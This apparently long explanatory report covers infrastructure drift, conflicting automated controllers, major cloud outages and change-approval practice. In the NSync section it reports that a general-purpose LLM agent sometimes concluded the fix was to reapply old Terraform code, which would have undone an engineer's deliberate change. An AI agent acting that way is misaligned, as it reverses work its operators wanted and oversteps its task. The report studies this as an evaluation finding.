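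A detector can't distinguish the forgotten login port from the raised connection limit. Both are settings that differ from the code, and neither records whether anyone still needs the change. HashiCorp leaves that decision to the team that owns the application, which is sensible but takes time. During an incident, it is safer to put the fix in the code as well, or to pause synchronisation before making it by hand. Pausing can be awkward because, when Argo CD generates many applications from one template, changing the synchronisation setting on a single application has no effect. Argo CD's rollback command is also unavailable while automatic synchronisation is on, so engineers have to reverse the change in Git.

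Rebuilding, which Fowler recommended for snowflake servers, also removes changes inside the machine that Terraform doesn't track. It works well for the shop's web servers, because everything on them is also stored elsewhere. But rebuilding the database from its code would create an empty one, and the orders would have to be restored from a backup. HashiCorp's *Import existing resources* similarly advises teams to import resources that they can't rebuild and to consider recreating those that can tolerate some downtime.

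A full rebuild also depends on the code describing all of production. Firefly (2026), a vendor of drift tools, notes that an organisation's code often covers only the parts that people created with it. Only 11% of the infrastructure staff Firefly surveyed had tested and validated their disaster recovery arrangements.

### NSync and the drafting of repairs

Writing a change back into the code by hand is slow, which is partly why people put it off. An engineer has to find every affected resource, work out where it belongs in the files and express it in Terraform's language. Adding a label directly takes one request to the provider, but adding it in code means finding the right file among dozens. Yang and colleagues built NSync, published in October 2025, to update the code using the provider's logs.

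NSync first discards requests that only read information, along with failed attempts that someone repeated successfully. A language model then labels each remaining request as a creation, deletion, update, attachment or detachment. Names alone are a poor guide, since a request called CreateTags updates an existing resource, while RunInstances creates a server. After labelling, the log for an afternoon's work at the shop might look like this:

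```
create  web-3
update  web-3               (add a label)
attach  disk-9 to web-3
detach  disk-9 from web-3
update  database_firewall   (admit web-3)
```

Fixed rules then reduce the log to its lasting effects. An update to a newly created resource is redundant because NSync can look up the final settings later. An attachment cancels a matching detachment. The two remaining entries are the creation of web-3 and the update to the firewall. Yang and colleagues call this step identifying the engineer's intent, but it establishes only what changed, not whether the engineer wanted the change to last.

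An agent drafts the code next. It checks its draft by repeatedly calling a read-only tool, since applying the draft would alter the live system. The tool lists the resources that still show drift and where they appear in the files. A second tool requires the agent to review and justify all its edits. After a successful repair, the agent can save what it learned about the project in a text file for next time. In one such file, the agent noted that a certain kind of rule is disabled with `is_enabled = false` in Terraform, although the provider's interface uses a different name.

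The researchers tested the agents on five public Terraform projects with between 47 and 1,930 resources. For each of 372 scenarios, they deployed an altered version of a project without updating the original code, so they knew what the repaired code should achieve. They based most of the alterations on AWS's instructions for common maintenance tasks. A repair counted as correct if Terraform then proposed no change except importing the resources created outside the code. The agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now well behind the best models, and made three attempts at each scenario.

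| Measure | General-purpose agent | NSync without saved notes | NSync with saved notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Pass@3 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed, and pass@3 is the share of scenarios in which at least one of three attempts succeeds. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, pass@3 would be 1 − (1 − *p*)³, which gives 0.87 for the general-purpose agent and 0.99 for NSync. Both actual scores are lower, so failures cluster in certain scenarios, especially for the general-purpose agent, and retrying helps less than it would if attempts were independent.

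Most of NSync's advantage seems to come from its tools. On one project, pass@3 fell from 0.98 to 0.60 without the tool that lists remaining differences. The general-purpose agent relied on Terraform's ordinary plans, which treat the code as correct. It sometimes concluded that the fix was to apply the old code, which would have undone the engineer's change. The saved notes helped less consistently, and on one project they lowered pass@1 from 0.70 to 0.65.

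For a team using NSync, pass@1 matters more unless someone can tell which of three drafts is right. A pass@1 of 0.80 means one draft in five is wrong. If a draft omits part of the change, the next apply may reverse that part and return the database limit to 100. If it renames a resource without recording the move, Terraform plans to delete the old one and create a new one, which could destroy the orders if the resource is a database. A careful engineer would catch both errors by reading a new plan. But if a draft leaves out a server that someone created by hand, the plan won't show it, because the server is in neither the code nor the state file.

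Yang and colleagues leave telling wanted from unwanted changes to future work, so a draft that passes the test can still do harm. For example, if an engineer opened the shop's database to the internet, a draft that wrote this change into the firewall file would count as a success.

### RIVA and unreliable diagnostic tools

Detectors depend on accurate answers from the systems they query. The Terraform run that looked in the wrong region got a valid answer, but about the wrong region. RIVA (Abuzakuk et al., March 2026) gives a similar example. A tool checks whether a machine is running by contacting its recorded address. If the network has since given that address to another device, that device replies, and the tool reports that the original machine is healthy.

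RIVA checks each property in more than one way. One agent runs diagnostic commands and records each command, its result and a short interpretation in a shared history. The other agent, the verifier, can't draw a conclusion about a property, such as whether a machine is reachable, until the history holds *K* results for it, each from a different tool. With *K* = 2, the agents might contact the machine's address and also try to log in. If the address had been reassigned, the first check could wrongly succeed, but the login would probably fail.

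The researchers compared RIVA with a single agent on AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud incidents from Microsoft Research. The agents had to detect faults, locate them or explain their cause. In some runs, the researchers made either the log tool or the performance-metrics tool return nothing, without an error message.

| Agent | All tools correct | Log tool faulty | Measurement tool faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
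| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, *K* = 1 | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, *K* = 2 | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, *K* = 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over the two faults, success rose from 27.3% for the single agent to 50.0% for RIVA with *K* = 2. The improvement appeared only when the verifier had to wait for a second result. With *K* = 1, RIVA still had two agents but did no better than the single agent. This is evidence against Abuzakuk and colleagues' explanation that most of the gain with correct tools came from dividing the work between two agents.

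The evidence that RIVA copes with faulty tools is weaker than it looks from the averages. RIVA scored higher overall with a faulty tool than with correct ones, which is hard to explain unless the difference was noise or the missing output had been a distraction. On fault-location tasks, where the tools seem to have mattered more, success fell from 40% to 20%. An empty answer is also easier to doubt than a plausible wrong one, such as the reply from the reassigned address. With *K* = 3, RIVA failed completely because the test environment didn't offer three different ways to check the same thing, so the agents kept searching until they ran out of steps.

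AIOpsLab tests incident diagnosis, and none of its tasks involves comparing a system with its infrastructure code. Confirming a result with a second, different check seems sound, and an engineer could check for the wrong-region error by trying to open the web page of the supposedly deleted server. But a tool that is right half the time on simulated incidents is not ready to trigger repairs without supervision.

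### How common drift is and how long it lasts

Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2025) examined its AWS customers' logs for March 2025 and found that 80% used at least one IaC tool. At least 38% also created or changed production resources by hand through the console. The true share is probably higher, because Datadog counted an organisation only if it found such a change in every AWS account it monitored for them. But a server created by hand is drift only if code is meant to describe it, and Datadog didn't check that.

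Surveys give higher figures. Firefly reports that 48% of teams make changes to production outside their code several times a week, that one in five has no process for detecting or repairing drift, and that only 7% can repair it automatically within an hour. Its summaries disagree on whether 35% of respondents tied drift to multiple costly incidents in the past year or, as the landing page for *The State of IaC 2026* (2026) says, a third tied it to a single costly incident. These figures are a rough guide at best, because Firefly sells tools for repairing drift and describes its sample only as "hundreds" of people.

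There is less evidence on how long drift lasts. The closest figure comes from a survey by Reach Security, another vendor, which found that organisations took an average of 8.3 days to fix identified problems (Smith, 2026, *Configuration Drift Is a Growing Cybersecurity Risk*). This figure covers the settings of security products and excludes the time before anyone noticed the problem. If a team made three changes a week outside its code and each lasted 8.3 days, about 3.6 would be in force at any moment. Reach Security (2026) also found that 97% of organisations had suffered a breach or "near miss" in the past year because of misconfigured security tools. The 74% that reported a confirmed breach is more informative, because "near miss" is a vague term.

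### What no comparison with the code can find

None of these methods would find the contractor's leftover entry in the shop's firewall file, because the code and the running firewall match. The audit log attributes the change to Terraform, acting on an approved edit. A drift-aware change set would show the same value in all three places. NSync would have nothing to repair, and RIVA could check the firewall in two different ways and correctly find both times that it matches the specification.

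To find declared-state decay, a team has to compare the configuration with something other than its own code. HCP Terraform offers a limited way to do this by letting engineers write conditions that the running infrastructure must meet, which it tests regularly. HashiCorp's examples include checks for certificates about to expire and unused access roles. A condition that only the web servers may connect to the database would have caught the contractor's entry, but someone at the shop would have had to write it, and a clean drift report would not have shown them the need for it.

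## When several automated controllers act on the same infrastructure

Argo CD's self-heal feature reverts changes made by other programs as well as those made by people. Large systems run many programs that change infrastructure automatically, and each can work correctly and still help bring down a service they all act on.

### Control loops and how they conflict

A controller repeats four steps: observe, compare, act and wait. The Kubernetes autoscaler, which changes how many copies of a program are running, does this every 15 seconds by default, according to *Kivi* (Liu, Lim and colleagues, 2023). *Kivi* also notes that Kubernetes controllers share a record of the cluster's state but have no common goal for the cluster as a whole.

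Loops can conflict in four ways:

- Two loops write the same setting, and each overwrites the other's value.
- A loop acts on an observation that is out of date.
- Two loops pursue goals that the system cannot satisfy together, so it swings back and forth.
- One loop's repair looks like a fault to another loop, which responds with a repair of its own.

Two controllers can repeatedly overwrite the same setting. Suppose the shop moves its web program to a Kubernetes cluster, and the configuration file specifies two copies of the program. Afternoon traffic would keep 4.8 copies fully busy, and the autoscaler is set to keep copies 60% busy, so it runs eight (4.8 ÷ 0.6). But a scheduled job re-applies the file every half hour, which sets the number back to two.

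Suppose also that the autoscaler multiplies the current number of copies by how busy they are, divides by 60% and rounds up. Each increase takes 75 seconds, 15 waiting for the next check and 60 for the new copies to start.

| Time since the reset | Copies running | How busy each copy is | Requests served | Copies the autoscaler asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 8 | 60% | 100% | 8 |
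| 0 seconds | 2 | 100% | 42% | 4 |
| 75 seconds | 4 | 100% | 83% | 7 |
| 150 seconds | 7 | 69% | 100% | 8 |
| 225 seconds | 8 | 60% | 100% | 8 |

The autoscaler needs three rounds because a copy can't be more than 100% busy, so that figure doesn't show how much work is going unserved. For two and a half minutes after each reset, some requests fail. If the traffic lasted all day, that would add up to two hours of errors, although both programs' logs would show only successful actions.

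The result depends on how fast the loops run. If Argo CD with self-heal replaced the scheduled job, it would reset the requested number of copies about five seconds after each increase, before any new copy had started. The shop would stay at two copies and fail 58% of its requests until traffic fell.

An engineer might fix this by deleting the number from the file, so that only the autoscaler sets it. Liu and colleagues describe a real case where this went wrong. Users applied an updated file without the number, and Kubernetes fell back on its default of one copy.

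Out-of-date observations are common because controllers usually read from a local copy of the cluster's state. A controller that restarts after a crash may also have missed changes made in the meantime. *KUBEDIRECT* (2026) describes a controller that has not received the scheduler's placement decision for a program and so sends the same program to be placed again. *Cache-Consistent Dynamic Load Balancing for Kubernetes Controllers* (2026) addresses old data in controllers that run as several instances. When an object moves from one instance to another, the paper's method blocks reads until the new instance's data is up to date. Two instances can still manage the same object for a few milliseconds. The paper treats this as acceptable because Kubernetes only requires a cluster to reach the desired state eventually. That is reasonable if the overlap leaves a surplus copy of a web program, which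 the controller can remove on its next pass, but not if it leads to deleted data, which the controller can't restore.

In another of Liu and colleagues' cases, opposing goals caused an endless loop. A program had ten copies on five machines. The scheduler, which chooses a machine for each copy, treated even spreading as a preference and also favoured certain machines. An optional controller called the descheduler, which removes badly placed copies, treated even spreading as a strict rule. The descheduler removed copies, a third controller created replacements, and the scheduler put the replacements on the same machines as before.

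Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, retell an incident in which a load balancer undid a temperature controller's fix. An air-conditioning failure made a server overheat, and the temperature controller put it to sleep. The load balancer treated the sleeping server as idle and assigned it more work, which made it overheat again. The cycle depended on temperature, which few people designing a load balancer would think to consider.

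### The Reddit outage of August 2016

On 11 August 2016 the discussion site Reddit went down for more than an hour. Neil Williams, who led the company's infrastructure team, explained what happened in *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture*, a talk published in 2017.

Reddit's autoscaler added and removed servers as traffic changed and replaced any that died. A small program on each server listed that server in a shared register, stored in ZooKeeper, and the autoscaler treated unlisted servers as unhealthy. Engineers were moving the register to a new ZooKeeper cluster. They planned to stop the autoscaler, switch every server to the new register, then switch the autoscaler over and restart it.

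They were about a third of the way through the servers when Puppet's half-hourly run restarted the autoscaler. The autoscaler was still reading the old register, which no longer listed a third of the servers, so it terminated that third.

It then started replacements automatically, as usual. But it also managed the cache servers, whose replacements started empty. Requests that the cache would have answered went to the databases, which couldn't handle them. The site took three hours to return to normal, according to The Register (2016). That report says engineers had switched off ZooKeeper and automation switched it back on. Williams's account is more reliable, since it comes from Reddit itself and explains why the servers disappeared.

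The engineers had created divergence drift when they stopped the autoscaler by hand, and Puppet corrected the drift by restarting the autoscaler. Pausing Puppet first would have prevented the outage. As a further safeguard, Williams suggests putting an exit command at the top of the autoscaler's script, so that restarting it would have done nothing.

Copies of a single tool can also interfere with one another. Parse.ly, a web analytics company, had an outage in June 2016 after a routine Chef run restarted two of its three ZooKeeper machines at exactly the same time. Restarting either machine alone would have been harmless, but ZooKeeper stops answering requests without a majority of its machines running.

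### The AWS outage of October 2025

The outage began at 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October 2025 in AWS's Northern Virginia region and ended at 2:20 PM the next day. It started with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. This account follows AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

To connect to DynamoDB, a program looks up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. The addresses belong to a large, changing set of load balancers, so AWS updates the records automatically. A program called the planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers for each name and how much traffic each should get. Three programs called enactors copy the plans into DNS. They work independently in separate groups of data centres, so that updates continue if one fails.

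An enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates the names one by one. Each update is a transaction, which prevents two enactors from leaving a mixture of two plans under one name. The transaction doesn't prevent an old plan from replacing a newer one. On 19 October the steps ran in this order:

1. One enactor passed its check and began applying a plan, but unusual delays forced it to keep retrying.
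2. The planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. Another enactor took one of the newest and quickly applied it to every name.
4. That enactor started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
5. At the same time, the slow enactor reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check dated from before step 3 and was no longer valid.
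6. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and every address under that name disappeared with it.

Programs could no longer look up DynamoDB's address, so they couldn't open new connections. The enactors couldn't repair the record because deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state that blocked all further updates. Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes and restored the records by 2:25 AM.

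The overwriting in step 5 would probably have done little damage alone, since the next plan would have replaced the old one. The clean-up then removed something still in use, as Cloudflare's address clean-up did four months later. AWS doesn't explain why the first enactor was so slow. Its summary is the only detailed account of these programs, though it does describe design faults that the company could have left out.

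The DNS fault lasted 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption continued for almost 12 more hours. AWS runs customers' virtual servers on its physical machines. A management program holds a lease on each machine, a temporary claim that it renews by checking the machine every few minutes. These checks needed DynamoDB, so leases ran out during the fault. Existing virtual servers kept running, but AWS doesn't start new ones on a machine without a lease.

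When DynamoDB recovered, the management program tried to renew leases across the whole region. It had so many to renew that attempts timed out before they finished, and the program queued more attempts. AWS had no procedure for this situation. At 4:14 AM engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting the machines the program ran on, which emptied the queues. The program had restored all the leases by 5:28 AM.

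The delays had left a backlog of network settings to send out, so new servers started without working connections. AWS's load balancers began using some of these servers too early, and health checks failed even though the equipment was healthy. A failed check removed a machine from DNS, and the next successful check put it back. This switching overloaded and slowed the health-check system, which triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. At 9:36 AM engineers turned the failover off, which ended the extra connection errors.

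Other automated systems reacted to the same problems. Failed health checks led automation to terminate servers behind Lambda, AWS's service for running short programs, when replacements were hard to start. Redshift, a data analysis service, replaces machines whose credentials expire. It began replacements that it couldn't complete, which made some customers' clusters unusable. AWS didn't finish restoring them until 4:05 AM on 21 October.

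AWS switched off the planner and enactors worldwide. Before turning them back on, it planned to fix the timing fault and add protection against incorrect plans. It also announced tests of lease recovery, a way to slow incoming work as queues grow, and a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover.

### Failures that continue after their cause has gone

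The lease program was still stuck nearly two hours after DynamoDB had recovered. Engineers call this a metastable failure, in which a temporary shock pushes a system into a bad state and the system's own behaviour keeps it there.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simulated server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally gets 30. A client program resends every unanswered request after four steps. With *P* requests waiting, about *P*/4 resends arrive in each step, and the server has room for only five. Resends outgrow the spare capacity when

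*P* > (35 − 30) × 4 = 20

The server can clear the backlog from a short surge in traffic. After a longer surge, it spends its time processing repeats of requests it has already answered. New requests wait, and the client resends those too. In another simulation, from *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), the queue still hadn't emptied ten minutes after traffic returned to normal. The shop could get into the same state after a reset if customers kept reloading pages that failed.

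The client could wait longer before each resend, or the server could answer original requests first. Either change lets the backlog clear without adding capacity.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites an earlier study that examined 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations and classed at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade as metastable. Most of these incidents were well known, so the figures suggest that metastable failures matter in the largest outages but don't show how common they are among ordinary failures.

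Farahbakhsh and colleagues also offer a general theory. They assign each component a number, *f*, that measures how far it is from a good state, where *f* is zero. The component's own actions never increase *f*. A metastable fault is a cycle of components in which each has an action that can increase the next one's *f* or stop it from falling. They prove that a system without such a cycle can't have a metastable failure. The proof assumes that each component would settle if the ones affecting it did, and that simultaneous actions have the same effect as the same actions taken one at a time in some order. Designers could therefore check pairs of components instead of the whole system, although they would have to know about every connection, including ones like temperature.

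They apply the theory to an unpublished incident at a large gaming platform, where a cluster manager was designed to keep a minimum number of servers active. Active servers sent it regular signals called heartbeats. If a server's heartbeats stopped, the manager put that server to sleep and woke another. Servers went to sleep immediately but took time to wake. After several servers crashed, the rest were so busy that they missed heartbeats. The manager put them to sleep before their replacements were ready, and the replacements were then overloaded too. The number of active servers kept swinging even after the crashed machines had recovered.

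Their solution is to delay the sleep command for longer than the time needed to wake a server plus the heartbeat timeout. If waking takes 60 seconds and the timeout is 10, the manager should wait more than 70 seconds. Replacements are then active before any server goes to sleep. The researchers prove that this works, but only in a simplified model in which overload ends as soon as enough servers are active.

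### How often controllers conflict

Conflicts between controllers seem to cause few of their failures. In *Who Watches the Watchers?*, Gu, Tang and colleagues studied 412 failures of 13 Kubernetes operators, controllers that each manage a particular application, such as a database. Of these failures, 215 came from an operator's interactions with something else. Only 9 of those 215 involved other controllers, while 91 involved the application the operator was managing.

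In one of those 91, an operator for the message system Kafka stored the desired timeout as the number 1000, but Kafka reported it as text. The operator treated the two as different, so it rewrote the setting and restarted Kafka every two minutes. A single controller can therefore get stuck in a loop if it misinterprets the state it observes.

The 9 cases probably understate the problem. The researchers sampled fixed bugs from each operator's own records, but if two controllers conflict because of how a customer set them up, neither project may have a bug to fix. Most of the applications also had only one operator, so conflicts were less likely than in a network or a shared group of servers. Even so, the study is good evidence that a team running one database operator should worry first about whether the operator is built on a correct understanding of the database. Half of the 215 interaction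 failures caused a full outage of the application.

### Ways to keep controllers from interfering

The simplest protection is to give each setting one owner, as when Terraform ignores a number that an autoscaler controls. Kubernetes can record which program set each field of an object and reject a file that would change another program's field, unless the engineer forces the change. Programs that use an older method of writing bypass this check. Someone also has to assign the owners, and an emergency change may need to override them. Ownership would not have stopped the scheduler and descheduler from undoing each other's work, because their goals conflicted even though they didn't write the same field.

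Some conflicts are easy to detect without assigning owners. *A Conflict-Aware Resource Management Framework for the Computing Continuum* (2025) describes software that reports a conflict when it has to keep re-applying the same specification. The shop's 48 resets a day would be easy to notice this way.

A lock lets only one program at a time change something. *A Network-State Management Service* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2014) describes how Microsoft used locks in Statesman, a service that managed network changes in ten of its Azure data centres. A program that upgraded routers took a high-priority lock on each router before working on it. The program that directed traffic could then no longer get its own lock on that router, so it moved traffic elsewhere. The upgrade began once the router carried no traffic.

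Locks make programs wait. According to Williams, Reddit's vote-counting programs slowed down in 2012 because many of them needed the same lock, and adding more programs made the slowdown worse. Dividing the votes among several queues helped for a few months. A lock also needs a time limit in case its holder crashes, but a slow holder may then keep working after the lock has expired. The slow AWS enactor had a similar problem because it relied on a check that was no longer valid.

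A version check at the moment of writing avoids that mistake. Kubernetes gives every stored object a version that changes with each write. A controller can include the version it read when it writes, and Kubernetes rejects the write if the object has changed since. If AWS's DNS transactions had compared the age of the two plans, they would have rejected the old plan in step 5. After a rejection, the controller has to read the new state and try again, and a slow controller may be rejected repeatedly because faster ones keep changing the object first.

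Checking one object also doesn't protect a rule that involves several. Sun and colleagues give the example of two switches that connect the same racks of servers. One program shuts down the first switch for an upgrade while another shuts down the second because it is faulty. Each program changes a different object, so both version checks pass and the racks lose their connection. This is write skew, as when the shop retired both web servers.

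*Garen* (2026) goes further by making all the changes in a controller's pass take effect together or not at all. It also analyzes 51 consistency bugs in Kubernetes controllers, many of which remain unfixed. Projects often rejected proposed fixes because they would break existing uses or slow the system down, which helps explain why such protection is not more common.

Rate limits restrict the damage even when nobody foresaw the conflict. Reddit designed its next autoscaler not to act on many servers at once, which would have prevented the mass termination. But a limit would also slow the removal of servers that really were faulty. Limits on separate controllers can also add up, so three controllers that may each remove 10% of the same servers can together remove 30%. AWS's new limit has this weakness if it applies to each load balancer separately, as the company's wording suggests.

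A single arbiter can limit the combined effect of changes from several controllers. In Statesman, programs propose changes instead of making them. The arbiter checks each proposal against changes it has accepted and against rules for the whole network, then makes the approved changes itself. One rule required 99% of rack-switch pairs in a data centre to keep at least half their normal capacity. When a faulty link had already reduced capacity in one part of a network, Statesman slowed upgrades there.

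Checking took between half a second and eight seconds in most data centres. Sun and colleagues advised that programs using Statesman should work on a scale of minutes, which would be too slow for some failures. The arbiter also needs an accurate model of how settings depend on one another. It is itself a controller, and can override manual changes. When staff reset one switch to its factory software by hand and returned it to service, Statesman upgraded the switch again. Sun and colleagues count this as a success, and it probably was, but Puppet was also overriding a manual change when it restarted Reddit's autoscaler.

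### Testing and proving that controllers behave

Most tools examine one controller at a time. *Automatic Reliability Testing For Cluster Management Controllers* presents Sieve, which gives a controller a disturbed view of the cluster, such as an old one, and compares the result with an undisturbed run. Sieve found 46 serious bugs in ten popular controllers, and developers confirmed 35 of them. Xudong Sun (2022) attributes 19 of the bugs to out-of-date state, more than to any other cause. Acto instead tries many different desired states, and Gu, Sun and colleagues (2023) report that it found 56 new bugs in eleven operators. Both results are strong evidence that developers' own tests miss faults in widely used controllers.

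A mathematical proof can cover cases that tests miss. *Anvil* (2024) presents a framework for writing controllers and proving that each one eventually brings the cluster to the desired state and keeps it there. The paper proves this for three controllers, which performed about as well as unverified ones. Farahbakhsh and colleagues object that the property assumes other components will stop disturbing the controller for long enough, which they don't do in a metastable failure. Such a proof is therefore valuable for a controller working alone but gives little assurance about two that keep interfering with each other.

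Kivi checks several controllers together by exploring every order in which their actions could happen. It uses simplified models of six Kubernetes controllers, written by Liu and colleagues, who tested it on eight cases based on real failures. It found the fault in all eight and raised no false alarms on corrected versions, in most cases within 100 seconds. Every fault could appear with no more than three machines and six copies of a program, so a small model may be enough to find many conflicts. But the researchers used the same cases to decide how large a cluster to search, so the results don't show how many conflicts appear only at larger sizes. Kivi also covers only the controllers that someone has modelled. It would have missed the cause of the Reddit outage because Puppet is not one of the six.

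## What change approval catches and what it misses

Statesman's arbiter was a program that checked each proposed change against the state of the whole network. In most organisations, people review changes instead, and they usually see a description of one change at a time. They can stop a change that is bad in itself, but it is harder for them to see small changes slowly adding up, and routine changes often skip their review.

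### The path of one change

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes advice on change control for federal agencies. NIST's *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (2011) breaks the process into nine steps. If the shop followed them to raise its database's connection limit from 100 to 200, they might go like this:

1. An engineer requests the change.
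2. The engineer records the request in a ticket.
3. Someone checks whether this kind of change needs individual approval.
4. A person with security knowledge analyses its likely impact.
5. Staff test the new limit on a copy of the database.
6. A board approves the change.
7. An authorised engineer makes it, perhaps in a scheduled window on a quiet night.
8. Someone verifies that the change went in correctly.
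9. Someone closes the ticket.

The board that reviews changes, which NIST calls a configuration control board and many companies call a change advisory board, can be as small as two people. Nobody should be able to propose a change and approve it alone, because a second person makes it harder for one careless or dishonest employee to do damage. Testing the change might reveal a technical problem, such as 200 connections needing more memory than the server has. When a scan later finds a change in the running system, staff can use the change ticket to look up who made it and whether it matches an approved request.

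NIST calls the approved configuration the baseline. Each approved change leads to a new baseline, and later scans compare the system with that version. Staff keep older versions for audits and in case they need to restore one.

The contractor's week of access to the shop's database could pass all nine steps. The board approves it because the contractor needs it. At step 8, someone confirms that the database accepts connections from any address, as intended. At step 9, someone closes the ticket while the entry that allows those connections is still in place. The new baseline includes the entry, so if an engineer later deleted it without a ticket, a scan would report the deletion as an unauthorised change.

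NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, turns much of this process into requirements. FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services sold to the US government, reproduces the current text in *Configuration Management (CM)*. Control CM-2 requires an organisation to keep a current baseline and review it at intervals the organisation chooses. CM-3 requires it to decide which kinds of change need control, review those changes with security and privacy in mind, and keep records. CM-6 calls for the most restrictive settings that still let the system do its work, and for approval of any deviation, but it doesn't require deviations to have an end date. A supplementary control, CM-3(7), calls for a review of past changes, but only to find unauthorised ones.

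### Changes that nobody reviews individually

No board could discuss every new user account, so most organisations pre-approve some kinds of change. ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, calls these standard changes. BMC, a software company, defines a standard change as a "low-risk, pre-authorized change that is well understood and fully documented". Such changes "do not require a new assessment each time" under Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university policy based on ITIL.

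NIST's guide has a similar category, with examples such as installing vendor security patches and creating or deleting users. Staff may make these changes "without further analysis or approval", although a footnote still requires them to test and document each one.

FedRAMP replaced its rules for cloud companies in June 2026. Under its *Significant Change Notification* (2026), a company must give 30 business days' notice before a change that transforms its service. It tells customers about a smaller, irregular change within 10 business days after finishing it. It sends no notice for a "routine recurring" change, such as an update to firewall rules. FedRAMP notes that these routine changes are often entirely automated. The exemption covers only notification, and FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) stresses that companies still need strict change management. But access widens over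 time through changes such as new users and new firewall rules.

Suppose the shop has a web page where suppliers enter delivery times, and its firewall admits only the suppliers' offices. When the list has three suppliers, a board classifies adding another supplier's address as a standard change. The board rightly judges the risk low, because the page shows only delivery times. Three years later the list has fifty addresses and another team has added customers' orders to the page, yet every ticket for a new address correctly records that the change matched the approved class.

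If each supplier has an independent 1% chance per year of letting an attacker into its office network, the chance that at least one of *n* suppliers does so is

1 − 0.99^*n*

which is about 3% for three suppliers and almost 40% for fifty. The board accepted a 3% yearly chance of exposing delivery times, and the shop now has an almost 40% yearly chance of exposing its customers' orders. No single ticket would have prompted anyone to reconsider.

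Giva's *The Complete Guide to Maximizing IT Change Management for Continuous Improvement* describes standard changes as ones that never cause incidents. Changes to the supplier list would meet that definition until an attack occurred, so a clean record doesn't help much in judging whether they are safe.

### The Rogers outage of July 2022

Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, had a procedure that gave later changes less scrutiny if earlier ones had succeeded. On 8 July 2022, more than 12 million of its customers lost mobile, internet or home phone service, and emergency calls failed. The outage lasted about 26 hours, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a consultants' report for Canada's telecoms regulator.

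Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade of its core network. It had rated the first change as high risk and the following ones as medium. Its risk algorithm lowered ratings after earlier successes, so the sixth phase got a low rating. With that rating, the change didn't need higher-level approval, extra scrutiny or a laboratory test.

In that phase, staff deleted a filter while tidying up the settings of some routers, the devices that direct network traffic. The filter had limited how much routing information reached the core routers. Without it, the core routers received more than they could process and crashed within minutes. Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because it had made several changes in the same window and engineers first suspected a different one.

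Five successes are weak evidence that a sixth change of a different kind will succeed. Even if the earlier phases had all been alike, each with a 10% chance of failure, all five would have succeeded 59% of the time. One deletion triggered the outage, and the core routers lacked protection against overload, so this wasn't a case of many small changes adding up. But it does show what can happen when approval is based on past successes instead of a new assessment of the change itself. Whether a laboratory test would have caught the error depends on how closely the laboratory resembled the live network, and Xona Partners also advised Rogers to improve that resemblance.

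### What DORA's surveys found about approval boards

It might seem that the answer is to send more changes to a board. The best-known evidence against this comes from DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud. DORA surveys people who work in technology and looks for correlations between their teams' practices and how well they deliver software. RedMonk (2025) lists its four traditional measures:

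- lead time, or how long a change takes to reach production
- how often the team deploys changes
- how long the team takes to restore service after a failure
- change failure rate, the share of deployments that fail

In the 2018 book *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim reported that teams needing outside approval for changes tended to have longer lead times, deploy less often and take longer to restore service. Outside approval had "no correlation with change fail rate" (quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *External approval ineffectiveness*). DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that the 2019 survey also found no evidence that formal external review was associated with fewer failures. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* adds that organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers.

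DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in larger batches, which fail more often. The survey data supported this explanation, which also fits the case for small, frequent changes. DORA still recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change, with automated tests to catch what the colleague misses.

These are strong reasons to think that boards slow teams down, but the evidence on failures is much weaker. The figure of 2.6 partly reflects how the measures are defined, because time spent waiting for a board counts towards lead time. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since DORA warns that organisations often respond to outages by adding approvals. Suppose 20% of a company's changes fail, and setting up a board cuts that to 15%. A rival without a board has always had a rate of 15%. A survey taken afterwards would show the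 same failure rate at both companies, even though the board worked.

Change failure rate is also a difficult measure. RedMonk reports that it didn't move consistently with the other three DORA metrics, and in 2024 DORA added a second measure of instability, the share of deployments that teams make to fix problems in production. People's estimates of their own failure rates are imprecise, which makes a real effect harder to detect. Respondents also probably wouldn't count a change as a failure if it exposed a database for two years without anyone noticing.

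### Boards in regulated and tightly connected systems

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed technology changes that financial firms made in 2019. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that 1.6% of the changes caused an incident, with 13,767 incidents in all. Among changes that firms considered major, 3.8% caused an incident, with 2,600 incidents in all. The other figures in this table are calculated from these.

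| Type of change | Number of changes | Caused an incident | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | About 68,000 | 3.8% | 2,600 |
| All others | About 790,000 | About 1.4% | About 11,200 |
| Total | About 860,000 | 1.6% | 13,767 |

Major changes were individually riskier, but about four fifths of the incidents came from changes not classed as major. A board that reviewed only major changes would not have prevented most of the incidents, even if it had made no mistakes.

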